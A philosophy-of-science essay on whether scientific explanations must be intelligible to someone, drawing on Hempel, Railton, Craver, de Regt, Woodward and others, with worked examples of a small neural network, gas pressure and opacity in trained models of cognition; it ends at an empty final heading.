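# Whether an explanation must be intelligible, and how to judge opaque models of the mind

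## What does it mean to say that a theory is unintelligible?

A scientific theory is intelligible when the people who use it can grasp it well enough to see what follows from it. Specialists can do this with most textbook theories. But supporters of a theory sometimes admit that they do not understand the thing that is supposed to do the explaining, such as a force with no known mechanism or a property of the brain that no human could grasp. Philosophers of science disagree over whether such a theory can explain anything, and whether the lack of understanding is a reason to think it false.

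The dispute used to be mainly about physics. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin held that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, recounts how quantum theory ended the hope of meeting that test. Physicists then had to argue about what other kind of understanding they could have. Psychology now has a similar problem, because some researchers offer neural networks as accounts of human thought. These programs can have billions of numerical settings that nobody can interpret.

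### Explaining and understanding

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum, and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. If the explanandum is that planets move in ellipses around the sun, the explanans might be Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The sentence "Newton's laws explain the orbits" mentions no person, but De Regt and colleagues point out that understanding always involves someone who understands, as well as an explanans and an explanandum. Much of the quarrel is about whether explanation also requires such a person.

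Understanding a theory is different from using it to understand a phenomenon. *No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens 2013) illustrates the difference with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory well enough to work out how it accounts for a candle going out under a jar. But the chemists who believed the theory did not understand combustion, because there is no phlogiston. On Strevens's view, understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, while understanding a theory requires only the ability to build or follow explanations that would be correct if the theory were true. Even when a theory is true, people can understand it without understanding why what it describes happens. Physicists understand general relativity well, but if that theory is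 fundamental, they have no explanation of why mass affects space-time in the way it describes.

Knowing that a theory is true takes less than either kind of understanding. Strevens imagines a person who has learned from a reliable source that Newton's laws are true and that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. For simplicity, he pretends that Newton was right. This person grasps very little of the content of Newton's second law, or cannot see how the derivation works. They know every proposition in the explanation but still do not understand the orbits. Höhl gives an everyday example in *Scientific Understanding*. She can know that she has blond hair by looking at it, but understanding why requires some grasp of other things, such as inheritance.

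The sense of understanding is the feeling that something makes sense. Creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year have this feeling, but Strevens denies that they understand the canyon. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability instead of a sensation. People who understand something can draw correct inferences about it, so an examiner can check their understanding, for instance by asking what would have happened under other conditions.

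### Five complaints under one word

In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory built from abstract arrays of numbers, lacked *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word for both picturability and intelligibility. He thought that we cannot understand what we cannot comprehend in space and time. Werner Heisenberg, the theory's main author, believed that a theory nobody could picture might still let us understand atoms. Matrix mechanics was merely unfamiliar. Physicists who spent long enough with the arrays could see what followed from them, and students now learn to do the same. Richard Feynman's later remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics, which Höhl quotes, can hardly mean that the theory was still too strange to use, since Feynman used it as well as anyone. He presumably meant that nobody grasps how nature can behave that way, which is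 a complaint about understanding the phenomenon.

A theory can also be too long or complex to survey. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer good enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise in it the properties that interest us, such as turbulence or temperature. Each line of the tape is easy to read, but there are too many lines to take in. A good summary, if one exists, would remove this difficulty.

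If a theory needs concepts that human beings cannot form, neither summaries nor extra time will help us understand it. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory when it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. The philosopher Colin McGinn has proposed that a property to which human minds are closed connects the brain with consciousness.

An account can also be unintelligible because nobody ever specified its content. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that for centuries writers used the word "sympathy" for a mechanism, in the cosmos or in the mind, whose start and end they could see but whose process they could not. If someone says only that grief passes from one person to another by sympathy, listeners who fail to understand have not missed anything. The speaker has only named the unknown process between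 two observations, and needs to describe it to make the account intelligible.

Last, a theory may be incoherent. The philosopher Hasok Chang, whose view de Regt and colleagues summarise, gives the example of a physical property with two different values in the same situation. If a person is told that the water at one spot in a cup is exactly 20 degrees and exactly 60 degrees at the same moment, they do not know what reading to expect from a thermometer or whether to drink. Chang holds that such a belief makes no sense to us because we would not know how to act on it, and he declines to call it a simple falsehood. Many logicians would call it necessarily false. On either view, a more intelligent mind would not understand it any better.

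### Intelligible to whom?

People who call a theory unintelligible often don't say to whom. They could mean the theory's own proponent, some specialist, every human being, or every possible mind.

A theory's proponent is the least important of the people who might fail to understand it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who has to predict how fast variants of a gene will disappear from a population by chance. The standard models assume that animals mate at random. When animals mate mostly with their neighbours, biologists often keep the assumption and correct for it by replacing the real headcount with a smaller number, called the effective population. The student has memorised the formulas for this number and when to use each, and solves straightforward problems correctly, but has no idea why the model should use any number other than the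 headcount. This doesn't make population genetics unintelligible, since the teacher understands it. Similarly, other people may understand a theory well even if the theorist who proposed it admits to not understanding it.

Scientists ordinarily expect at least some specialist to understand a theory. Even this standard is looser than it looks, because large projects divide the work among groups, and Humphreys observes that no one person may then understand the whole process. Whether the group understands it depends partly on how we define "understand". Humphreys would go further and stop treating human abilities as the measure of all scientific knowledge. He thinks computers are already superior authorities in a growing number of fields, which leaves us with what he calls the "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own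 abilities.

Whether a theory is unintelligible depends on who is trying to understand it. In 1926, matrix mechanics was intelligible to a circle of physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen and to few others. No human could understand Weinberg's tape, but a mind with a vastly larger memory might. A theory that requires concepts humans cannot grasp is unintelligible to all of us, though perhaps not to another kind of mind. A theory is unintelligible to every possible mind only if it is incoherent or lacks a specification, and in the second case only until someone supplies one.

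### Three questions that people run together

If nobody understands a theory, we can ask whether it can be an explanation, whether its unintelligibility is evidence that it is false, and whether anyone should accept it or rely on it. The first question is about what explanations are, the second is about what is probably true, and the third is about what to do. Answering one does not settle the others.

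Medicine shows how easily different objections to opaque systems can be confused. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) observes that scientists now depend on computer systems that they often cannot make transparent. Hospitals can use similar systems, networks that diagnose illness from decades of patient records but whose builders often cannot give reasons for a particular diagnosis. Creel reports that doctors distrust these tools and fail to use them even when tests have shown that they reduce error. A doctor who refuses may think that the program does not explain the patient's illness, which may well be right. The doctor may think that a diagnosis without reasons is more likely to be wrong, an objection that the record of reduced error directly addresses. Or the doctor may think it improper to treat a patient on grounds that nobody can state. The record of accuracy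 is also relevant to that worry but does not settle it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The hardest current cases are trained networks. A trained network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns the strength of each connection, called a weight, from examples instead of having a programmer set it. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, shows how such a program computes, using an example with five units and weights he chose himself.

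Two input units, A and B, feed two middle units, C and D, usually called hidden units, and these feed one output unit, E. Each unit holds a number, its activation. A unit passes its activation along each connection after multiplying it by the weight there, and the receiving unit adds up what arrives. Green sets A to 1 and B to 0. The weights into C are 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B. Those into D are 0.4 and 0.2, and those into E are 1.5 from C and 0.8 from D. Then:

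- C = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.3) = 0.5
- D = (1 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.4
- incoming activation at E = (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 1.07

E takes the value 1 if its input exceeds its threshold of 1.0, and 0 otherwise. Its input is 1.07, so E turns on.

That run covers one of four cases. With A off and B on, only 0.61 arrives and E stays off. With both on, 1.68 arrives and E turns on, and with both off nothing arrives. So E turns on exactly when A is on, and B makes no difference. Someone who knows this rule understands the network in a way that someone who has only traced the first run does not, because the rule covers every case without any multiplication. But a small change in one weight can change the rule. If the weight from A to C drops from 0.5 to 0.45, A alone sends just 0.995 to E, and E turns on only when A and B are both on. Looking at that weight by itself would not reveal either rule.

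Useful networks get their weights by training, in which the weights start at random values and a learning rule adjusts them with each example until the outputs come close to the right answers. Green trained a network called LOGINET2 on 80 per cent of the standard transformations of elementary logic, such as the step from "if p then q" to "not p, or q", and it then handled the other 20 per cent correctly without further training. An older program, the Logic Theorist of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, made the same sort of step by explicit instructions, and a reader can point to the line that removes the "if" and inserts the "or". LOGINET2 has no such line, and the same set of weights performs all the transformations. Its input and output units stand for logical expressions, but the hidden units between them stand for nothing that a logician would recognise.

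In practice, a person cannot trace the steps of a network with billions of weights. One run takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A person who did one every second, day and night, would need about 32 years per billion weights to compute the output for a single input.

Creel argues that someone who lived long enough to finish the arithmetic would still be missing something, because having every step does not show how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Tracing one input also would not show what the network does with the next. Green's example avoids this problem because its two on-off inputs allow only four cases, which can be described in one sentence. A large network accepts far more inputs than anyone could list, and its units usually do more than add, so its layers do not reduce to a simple sum as they do in Green's example. There may be a short description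 of what such a network does, but this is not guaranteed, and working through the arithmetic does not provide one.

### Opacity

A model is opaque when people can compute its outputs but cannot follow or summarise how it reaches them. The most widely used definition in philosophy is Humphreys's, which applies to processes in general. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

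Both definitions depend on who the knower is, and the weaker one also depends on the time, so a process can be opaque to a student in October and clear to the same student in June. What counts as relevant also varies. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

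Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer to a property of the system or to the situation of the humans who face it. Both descriptions seem fair for a very large network, since the number of weights is a property of the network but is too large only relative to what people can understand.

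Creel instead asks what a person fails to know, and separates three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data and a particular machine. In Green's network, knowing that "E turns on exactly when A is on" is knowledge of the algorithm. Understanding how the units and weights combine to produce that pattern is knowledge of the structure, and knowing the calculation that ended in 1.07 is knowledge of a single run.

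A person can have any of these without the others. Climate modellers, for example, patch their programs with fixes that have no theoretical motive and only keep the parts working together, and eventually the program may no longer follow the algorithm on paper. Cosmologists working on a dark energy survey found coding errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages for the same calculation. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, a fault that reading the code would not reveal.

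The gap in our understanding of trained networks is typically at the level of the algorithm. Engineers know the rule by which the network learned because they wrote it, and they can print out every weight and, for any given input, record every activation. But, as Creel puts it, they do not know how the *learned* algorithm brings about its results. Publishing the code and the weights would therefore not remove this kind of opacity.

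### Three accounts of one behaviour

Many people who are told that the guard leaves if the alarm rings will agree that either the alarm does not ring or the guard leaves. They accept some rewordings of this kind and reject others, and their mistakes are far from random. Suppose psychologists have collected many such judgements and want to know how people arrive at them. Asking people how they reason will reveal little because, as Crooked Timber remarks, many processes in our brains are inaccessible to us even where we can track their inputs and outputs.

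Suppose one psychologist proposes that people replace "if p then q" with "not p, or q", and make mistakes when the sentence contains more than one "not". Anyone can learn this rule in a minute and work out what it predicts for an untested sentence. Suppose also that it predicts 70 per cent of people's judgements correctly.

A second psychologist trains a large network on the judgements of half the people and tests it on the other half, where it predicts 85 per cent of judgements correctly. (Both figures are invented for the example.) Nobody can say how it does so. The network is unintelligible because of its size and complexity, even though its content is fully specified, including the exact value of each weight. Green doubts that such a network is a theory of reasoning.

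The third account is that some property of the brain that human beings cannot grasp produces the judgements. This is presented as a case of cognitive closure, and there may be such a property. But the sentence "some property we cannot grasp produces it" is easy to understand. Like the old talk of sympathy, it lacks a specification, and it would fit just as well if people had made the opposite judgements. If a mind with richer concepts than ours wrote out the full theory of that property, the theory might explain human reasoning completely and predict it better than the network does. The sentence we have doesn't let us predict how the next person who hears about the alarm and the guard will judge.

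## Can something be an explanation if nobody understands it?

Suppose a property of the brain that no human can understand produces people's judgements about the alarm and the guard. Some philosophers would say the judgements have an explanation that we will never find. Others would say nothing explains the judgements until there is an account of the property that somebody could use to see why people judge as they do. Since the middle of the twentieth century, largely because of Carl Hempel's arguments, most philosophers of science have thought that whether something is an explanation does not depend on what goes on in anyone's mind.

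### Hempel against familiarity and empathy

In Hempel's covering-law model, an explanation is an argument. Its premises state laws of nature and the conditions at the time, and its conclusion describes what is being explained. One of his examples is a car radiator that cracks overnight. The radiator was full of water and tightly closed, the temperature fell below freezing, water expands when it freezes, and the pressure was more than the metal could bear. Anyone who knew all this in advance could have expected the crack. Whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them does not depend on who reads the argument.

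Some of Hempel's contemporaries thought that an explanation had to reduce the unfamiliar to the familiar or, in history, let us empathise with the people whose actions it described. As Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues recount in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Hempel objected that many good explanations appeal to principles that were utterly unfamiliar when scientists introduced them, such as Newton's law of gravitation. He also objected that a historian can explain what a paranoiac did even though most readers cannot empathise with paranoiacs. Hempel accepted that stories about fate or hidden powers may resolve a person's perplexity, but that does not show that the stories can be tested. In a passage quoted by Craver (2014) in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, he says that science aims for a testable conception of the world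 with "a clear, logical bearing on our experience".

Hempel also compared explanation with mathematical proof. Whether a teacher succeeds in proving a theorem to a class depends partly on the class. But logicians have another concept of proof, on which a series of steps either is a proof or is not, whether or not anyone understands it. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation like that one.

Hempel's objections work well against the idea that understanding is a feeling, but less well against Ylikoski's view that it is an ability. Wilkenfeld (2014), in *Functional explaining*, suggests that Hempel and his co-author Paul Oppenheim gave little weight to any kind of understanding except a feeling and the knowledge of a covering-law argument. If those were the only kinds, requiring explanations to produce understanding would be pointless. Requiring the feeling would let in stories about fate, and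 requiring knowledge of the argument would add nothing to the argument itself. But a person can learn to use an unfamiliar principle, and can work out what a paranoiac will do next without feeling empathy. Hempel's objections therefore leave open whether an explanation needs someone who can use it.

### Railton's ideal text

The explanations people give rarely look like Hempel's arguments. A mechanic who looks at the cracked radiator says "it froze" and mentions no law. Around 1980 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that such remarks explain by supplying information about what he called the ideal explanatory text. For the radiator, this text would cover every cause of the crack, every cause of those causes, the mechanism at each step, and the derivation of each law from more basic ones. Railton accepted that nobody could ever write it down, and that it would be infinitely long if time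 had no beginning. The mechanic's remark gives a small part of this text, and a metallurgist's report on where the metal was weakest gives another.

On this view, almost every event has a full explanation that no human will ever understand. We understand fragments, and the ideal text is the standard for judging them. A neighbour who says that a thrown stone cracked the radiator is wrong because no stone appears in the text.

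But a text that nobody writes or reads is an odd sort of text. The causes and laws entirely determine its contents, so it is tempting to drop the text and say that the causes and laws are themselves the explanation.

### Explanations as things in the world

Wesley Salmon described this view, the ontic view, in 1989. He said that the statements we call explanations only report the actual explanations, which "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Craver defends the view using the example of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which neurons signal. He thinks that the sentence "the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential" could be true even if nobody had ever known it. The sentence "Jon explains the action potential" describes a lecturer addressing an audience. The two sentences seem to use "explain" in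 different senses, because combining them into "Jon and the ions explain the action potential" sounds like a joke.

Craver says people use the word "explanation" for four things: an act of communication, a text or model that carries information, a mental act of applying a representation to something puzzling, and the facts in the world that produce the phenomenon. Only the facts can exist without thinking creatures. He says the German verb *erklären* lacks this ambiguity because it contains the idea of making something clear.

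Craver supports the ontic sense by pointing to things we naturally say: that there are undiscovered phenomena that have explanations, that science aims to discover explanations, and that some phenomena may be too complex for us ever to understand or model but still have explanations. He thinks these sentences would be awkward or nonsensical if every explanation needed someone to represent it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a follower of Hempel can arguably say all of these things too, as Ken Aizawa suggests in a comment that Craver reports in a footnote. The follower would define explanation in terms of what a reasoner *could* rationally expect, not what anyone does expect. "There is an explanation that nobody has found" would then mean that there is a good argument nobody has constructed.

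Craver's better argument concerns how we tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose Jon tells his students that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential. The students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but they do not understand the action potential. The fault lies in what Jon said about neurons, and we cannot find it by studying how well he communicated. Accurate accounts can also fail to explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that describe how easily each kind of ion crosses the membrane as the voltage changes. The equations were surprisingly accurate and neuroscientists could use them, but, as Hodgkin and Huxley themselves said, they did not explain how the membrane lets more ions through at one moment than at another. To explain that, scientists had to discover channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. The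 equations fell short because they did not describe these channels, not because their readers failed to understand them.

Craver makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Paul Churchland's view that we understand something when the networks in our brains activate a suitable prototype, a learned pattern that stands for a general type. Craver imagines a man called Ike, who belongs to a gang, weighs 210 pounds, plays guitar and works as a bookie. If we know Ike well, thinking of him activates a prototype that includes all these facts. His gang membership helps to explain why he is a bookie and his weight probably doesn't, but both are in the prototype. To say which one explains his job, we have to ask what led Ike to take it.

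Critics of the ontic view reply that facts do not explain anything on their own. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, quotes William Bechtel's remark that "mechanisms do not explain themselves", and illustrates it with a pot of boiling water. Physicists can model the change from liquid to gas only by treating the pot as infinitely large, and they find it hard to explain how a finite number of molecules produces the change. The pot contains the molecules responsible, but pointing at it doesn't help us explain why water boils. Bokulich (2016), in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, rejects the ontic view. She thinks that explaining is an activity that uses representations, and that we explain, in the first instance, a phenomenon as represented within a research programme.

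Wright and van Eck (2018) object in *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* that we judge explanations as better or worse, and that these judgements apply to representations. Craver agrees that ontic explanations are neither true nor false, and neither good nor bad. He therefore cannot call the flow of ions a good explanation, only something that a good explanation describes.

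Craver could accept this without losing much. His main claim, that a representation conveys explanatory information only when it describes the facts responsible for the phenomenon, stands even if we stop calling the facts themselves an explanation. Hochstein reports that Mark Povich, in a paper written with Craver, says Craver has backed away from the claim that explanations are structures in the world. The 2014 paper still calls them "full-bodied things", so his position is not entirely clear. In either version, the argument from Jon's lecture shows that understanding an account is not enough to make it a correct explanation, but it does not show that understanding is unnecessary.

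### The simulation that nobody can take in

Defenders of objective explanation have another argument, which uses cases too complex for any human being. It goes as follows:

1. A complete and accurate computer simulation of a person's nervous system would explain that person's behaviour.
2. The simulation would be so complex that no human could take it in.
3. So something can explain behaviour even though no human can use it to understand the behaviour.
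4. So explanation does not require understanding.

Braverman and colleagues trace the simulation to a book that Craver published in 2007, and a similar case to J. D. Trout. In the same year, Trout imagined a written account of how a species arose that was too long and intricate for anyone to follow. In 2014 Craver supported the argument with work by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who showed that even simple mechanisms overwhelm people if they have more than a handful of parts. Scientific explanations have no such limit, so Craver thinks it would be wrong to say that a phenomenon has no explanation just because its mechanism is too complicated for us to understand.

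Few people would deny that the simulation would be too complex for us to understand, but it is less clear that it would explain anything. If "accurate" means only that the simulation's outputs match the person's behaviour, then by Craver's own standards it would not be an explanation. He describes a neuron that drives two others, which have no influence on each other. A model could predict the activity of one driven neuron from that of the other without explaining it. So the simulation also has to get the causes right.

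Craver says that an explanatory text should contain all and only the relevant factors. A complete simulation would contain all of them, but it would also contain everything else. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but he would call an explanation of someone's cancer deeply flawed if it included the colour of her fingers. Suppose the simulated person raises his hand to vote. The simulation includes both the neurons that led him to do so and those regulating his digestion, and the program does not mark which are which.

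Suppose a psychologist were given a perfect living copy of the voter. When someone calls for a vote, both men raise their hands. The copy contains every cause in the right arrangement, but the psychologist now has two people to explain instead of one. A simulation is more useful than the copy mainly because somebody can learn from it by stopping it, inspecting it and changing its parts. A defender of the argument could say that the simulation contains an explanation among all the irrelevant detail, but then a shorter text could state that explanation, and people might be able to understand it. The defender could instead say that representing all the causes correctly is enough to explain, but that is the claim the other side denies, and the argument gives no independent reason to believe it.

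The argument may also use "explanation" in one sense in the premise and another in the conclusion. Waskan (2011) argues in *Intelligibility and the CAPE* that arguments of this kind exploit the word's ambiguity. Craver himself distinguishes four senses of the word, which shows how this could happen.

| What "explanation" means | Is the simulation one? | Does it require understanding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
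| Facts that produce the behaviour | No, the real nervous system produces it | No |
| A text or model | Disputed | Disputed |
| A successful act of explaining to people | No, because they cannot follow it | Yes |
| A mental act of applying a representation | No, because no human can hold it in mind | Yes |

If "explanation" means the facts, the conclusion is true, but the simulation does nothing to support it. If it means a successful act of communication or a mental act, the simulation is not an explanation, and the argument fails at its first premise. The argument can only work if "explanation" means a text or model, but then its first premise assumes what the two sides disagree about. So Waskan's charge seems fair against anyone who infers from "the vote has an explanation" that "the simulation is an explanation of the vote".

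Braverman and colleagues also question the last step. They require only that an explanation be *capable* of making something intelligible. A text could be an explanation even if nobody read it, just as a liquid can be a solvent of salt even if nobody puts salt in it. If the text is too hard for every human, the answer depends on whose understanding counts. A being with a much larger memory might be able to use the simulation. If that being counts, the simulation can produce understanding, so it is not a counterexample. If no being could make sense of the simulation, Braverman and colleagues would not call it an explanation, and most people in their survey without much science training tended to agree.

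But this defence makes the requirement very weak. If an explanation only has to be intelligible to some imaginable mind, almost every accurate account will qualify, and the two sides will agree about nearly every case. They disagree more seriously if actual scientists have to understand the explanation.

### De Regt's requirement of an intelligible theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt defends an intelligibility requirement in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). Kareem Khalifa sets out the argument in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One aim of science is to provide correct explanations, and scientists must use intelligible theories to provide them. So science needs intelligible theories to achieve its aims.

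"Using" a theory here means exercising the skill and judgement needed to build explanatory models with it. An astronomer applying Newton's laws, for example, has to decide for herself whether to treat a planet as a point, which forces to ignore, and what approximations to make. De Regt defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it. According to Lawler's *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, the main qualities for de Regt are that we can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes, and that it unifies different phenomena. None of these is required, since a physicist who thinks in pictures may need a theory she can visualise, while a colleague who is good at algebra may not.

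De Regt also gives a test of intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. De Regt makes clear in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that the theory need not truly describe what lies beneath the observations. Strevens and Craver would both disagree with that.

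His standard example, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is a gas in a closed, rigid vessel. According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of a huge number of moving molecules, and its pressure comes from their hitting the walls. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who can reason like this can handle other cases too. For example, if we squeeze the gas into a smaller vessel at the same temperature, the pressure rises because the molecules travel less far between hits on the walls.

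The calculation comes later. Imagine a molecule of mass *m* bouncing back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart:

- It hits a given wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds.
- Each hit reverses its motion and gives the wall a push of 2*mv*.
- The average force on the wall is therefore 2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*.

The speed is squared because a faster molecule hits the wall both more often and harder. Heating a gas from 27°C to 90°C raises its absolute temperature from 300 to 363 kelvin, or by 21 per cent. Absolute temperature is proportional to the average of *v*², so typical speeds rise by 10 per cent. The hits are 10 per cent more frequent and 10 per cent harder, and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the pressure also rises by 21 per cent. A technician who looked up the pressures in a table would get the same number, but if that is all she can do, she does not know why the pressure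 rises or what would happen in a vessel that is not in the table.

A supporter of the ontic view will say that gas molecules pushed harder on the walls of heated vessels long before anyone thought of the kinetic theory. De Regt can agree, because he is interested in the explanations that scientists construct. He can also fairly complain that philosophers who define explanation as the description of a mechanism have not said why such descriptions help anyone to understand.

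It is less clear that de Regt has shown that explanations require understanding. Lawler finds two views in de Regt's book. In some places it treats understanding as the product of explanation, which suggests that there is no explanation without it. But de Regt's criterion leaves room for explanations that provide no understanding because they are not based on an intelligible theory. On this weaker view, something can be an explanation even if nobody understands it, though scientists should want more. The argument from skill seems to support only the weaker view. It shows that people need intelligible theories to produce explanations, which doesn't imply that the explanations themselves must be intelligible.

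Another objection is that de Regt's conditions let in too much. Khalifa's review gives the example of just-so stories, which people make up after the event to fit the facts. These can be easy to follow, consistent and compatible with everything we have observed, but it is hard to see how they provide understanding. De Regt rules out intelligent design, the view that a designer shaped living things, because it has no theoretical principles for building specific explanations that fit the evidence. But he accepts that psychology and sociology have only loose principles, and Khalifa is not sure that those principles do any better.

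In an old puzzle, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but most people would deny that the shadow explains the height. De Regt accepts that in some contexts it does. Someone who finds that incredible will conclude that intelligibility and agreement with observation are not enough for an explanation, but can still accept de Regt's claim that intelligibility is necessary.

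### Woodward on what people can use

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward gives an objective account of explanation. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* summarises it as the view that if one thing explains another, we could bring about, stop or change the second by acting on the first, and we could predict how. Heating a gas, for example, changes its pressure whatever we think about it. But Woodward also requires that the people who use an explanation be able to recognise whatever does the explaining and see how it bears on what is being explained.

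He argues against the idea that ordinary explanations work because of a hidden structure, such as Railton's ideal text. In an example from Michael Scriven, someone explains a stain on the carpet by saying that her knee hit the desk and knocked over the ink bottle. Her listener now understands how the stain got there, though neither of them knows the laws of mechanics that govern knees, desks and bottles. If the explanation worked by means of those laws, it is hard to see how it could have helped the listener. More plausibly, it worked because they both know that the bottle would have stayed upright if her knee had not hit the desk.

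Railton could reply that the ideal text was meant as a standard for whether the remark about the knee is correct, not as a description of what is in the listener's head. This seems right, but it means that the unread parts of the text contribute nothing to anyone's understanding. Siegel raises a different objection. He says many of Woodward's followers think that explaining a phenomenon by providing a model is also understanding it, and he disagrees. If he is right, a person could use a model to explain something and still not understand it.

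Woodward's requirement gives a sensible result for the simulated voter. Nobody has access to the whole simulation in the sense he requires. But an experimenter could switch off one group of simulated neurons, run the program again and find that the hand stays down. She could then use that result to explain the vote, even though she could not grasp most of the simulation.

### Defining explanation by what it does

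Wilkenfeld defines explanations as the sorts of things that bring about understanding under the right circumstances and in the right way. Attempts to explain often fail, for example because the listener has conflicting beliefs or the explanation demands too much computation. In his view, the speaker still had an explanation to give if its content *could* have been used in a successful act of explaining.

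This makes Wilkenfeld more willing to count unread texts as explanations than one might expect. He thinks excessive computation can interfere with an explanation, as noise can interfere with a lecture. So he could perhaps accept the simulated nervous system as an explanation, if it would give someone understanding in some suitable circumstances.

Defining explanation in terms of understanding would be circular if understanding a phenomenon just meant grasping an explanation of it, as Strevens holds. Wilkenfeld says that philosophers have only recently developed accounts of understanding that avoid this circle without reducing understanding to a feeling. In his own account, roughly, we understand something when we can adjust our mental representation of it to draw useful inferences. Khalifa instead holds, in *EMU Defended*, that the philosophy of how we come to know explanations can capture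 every worthwhile idea about understanding. If Khalifa is right, there is little point in using understanding to define explanation.

Some of the best support for Wilkenfeld's view comes from mathematics. In *Functional explanation in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2019) observe that mathematicians regularly call some proofs explanatory and others not, though no philosophical account of what they mean is widely accepted. For example, there are several ways to prove that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. One proof checks that the formula holds for 1, then shows that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Another pairs the numbers off from the two ends. When *n* is 100, the pairs are 1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. (When *n* is odd, the middle number counts as half a pair.) Both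 proofs are valid, but many people feel that only the pairing shows them *why* the formula holds.

This is awkward for Hempel's comparison, because two arguments can be equally good proofs and still differ in how well they explain. The difference can't be that only one proof describes the causes, since numbers have no causes. Wilkenfeld can say that the proofs produce different kinds of understanding. But Craver includes symmetries among his candidate ontic structures, so he could say that the pairing reveals a symmetry in the sum that the other proof leaves out. The example therefore does not decide between Wilkenfeld and Craver.

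### The dispute between Trout and de Regt

In 2002 Trout argued against using the sense of understanding to judge explanations. According to *Understanding Physics* (2021), he argued that scientists have often felt that they understood something when their explanation was wrong. De Regt replied in 2004 that Trout "denounces understanding as irrelevant, if not dangerous" to the pursuit of knowledge, and that Trout preferred a view on which explanations require only accurate theories. De Regt instead proposed an account based on scientists' skills and the intelligibility of theories.

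Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, called de Regt's reading a fundamental misinterpretation. He said that his article had distinguished genuine from counterfeit understanding, and that de Regt had failed to address the distinction. Trout seems to be right, since warning about counterfeit understanding does not imply that genuine understanding is worthless. But de Regt's reading has some basis. Wilkenfeld remarks that even if Trout meant to discuss only the feeling of understanding, he does not seem to expect much from a more useful, objective kind.

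Correcting the misreading would not end the disagreement. On the objectivist view, people gain genuine understanding by having a correct explanation, but their understanding does not help make it correct. De Regt thinks scientists cannot have a correct explanation without the skills to use the theory behind it. Trout objects that this view obscures the nature of scientific explanation.

One reason to agree with Trout is that intelligibility varies. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks 2003) says that which theories are intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. If physicists in one city reason easily about molecules, while those in another have only ever thought of heat as a fluid, the kinetic theory is intelligible only in the first city. If an explanation had to be intelligible, the motion of molecules would explain the pressure of a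 gas only in the first city, even though heated gases behave the same way in both.

De Regt can reply that this variation does not make intelligibility a matter of taste. An examiner could check whether a group of physicists can see what follows from a theory, and explanations in both cities must fit the observations and be consistent. The second point is weaker than it seems, because de Regt treats even fit and consistency as values that scientists may rank and apply differently in different cases.

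A better reply would be that intelligibility determines who can explain the pressure. The physicists in the second city can't explain it yet. If they learn to reason about molecules, they will discover something that was already true of their own vessels. But a supporter of the ontic view can agree with all of this.

### What the two sides can agree on

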